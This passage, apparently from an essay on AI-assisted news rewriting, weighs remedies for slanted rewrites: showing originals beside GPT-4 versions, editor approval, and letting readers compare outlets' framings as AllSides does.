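Showing the original alongside the rewrite lets readers recover whatever was removed, including facts they didn't know to look for. It also takes longer to read, and the comparison itself can influence judgment. The crowdworkers thought the human editors had added information in 23 percent of cases when the human versions appeared beside GPT-4's direct rewrites, but in 33 percent when they appeared beside its longer critique-based ones. In the FEMA experiment, readers' trust fell after they learned about the AI and saw the original. A publisher might not welcome that, but lower trust was appropriate if the rewrite had left out one side of the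 argument.

Of these remedies, only an editor's approval can bring in new evidence before publication, because an editor can call the tenants or ask the police who fired. Approval takes time, especially with a model that makes as many extra changes as GPT-4 did on Wikipedia. An editor with 200 rewrites to approve in a morning will probably read few of them closely. Editors also have to be free to refuse, which is what the Law360 union wanted when it asked for the company's bias tool to be voluntary.

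The remaining option is to let readers choose among several versions. AllSides does this with coverage from different outlets instead of rewrites. Its *Disregarding Trump criticism, Fox host refers to 'AI' instead of 'super intelligence'* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post story and appears alongside coverage from outlets that AllSides rates differently. Bream, the Fox host, is "disregarding" criticism in the headline from the Post, which is in the "lean left" group, and "doubles down" in the one from the Washington Examiner, which is in the "lean right" group. In the headline listed for Newsweek, which AllSides rates as center, Hume "rips" Trump's demand, although the headline on Newsweek's own page uses the milder "rebukes".

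Someone who reads all three versions can see how each verb frames the event, including the competing frames that a single rewrite would remove. But many people will choose the version they already agree with, and the hostile media effect suggests that they will consider it the fair one. Offering a choice also still requires a standard, because AllSides has to decide which outlets count as center and which words to use on its own pages. In October 2026, it announced that it uses "assisted dying" rather than "assisted suicide".
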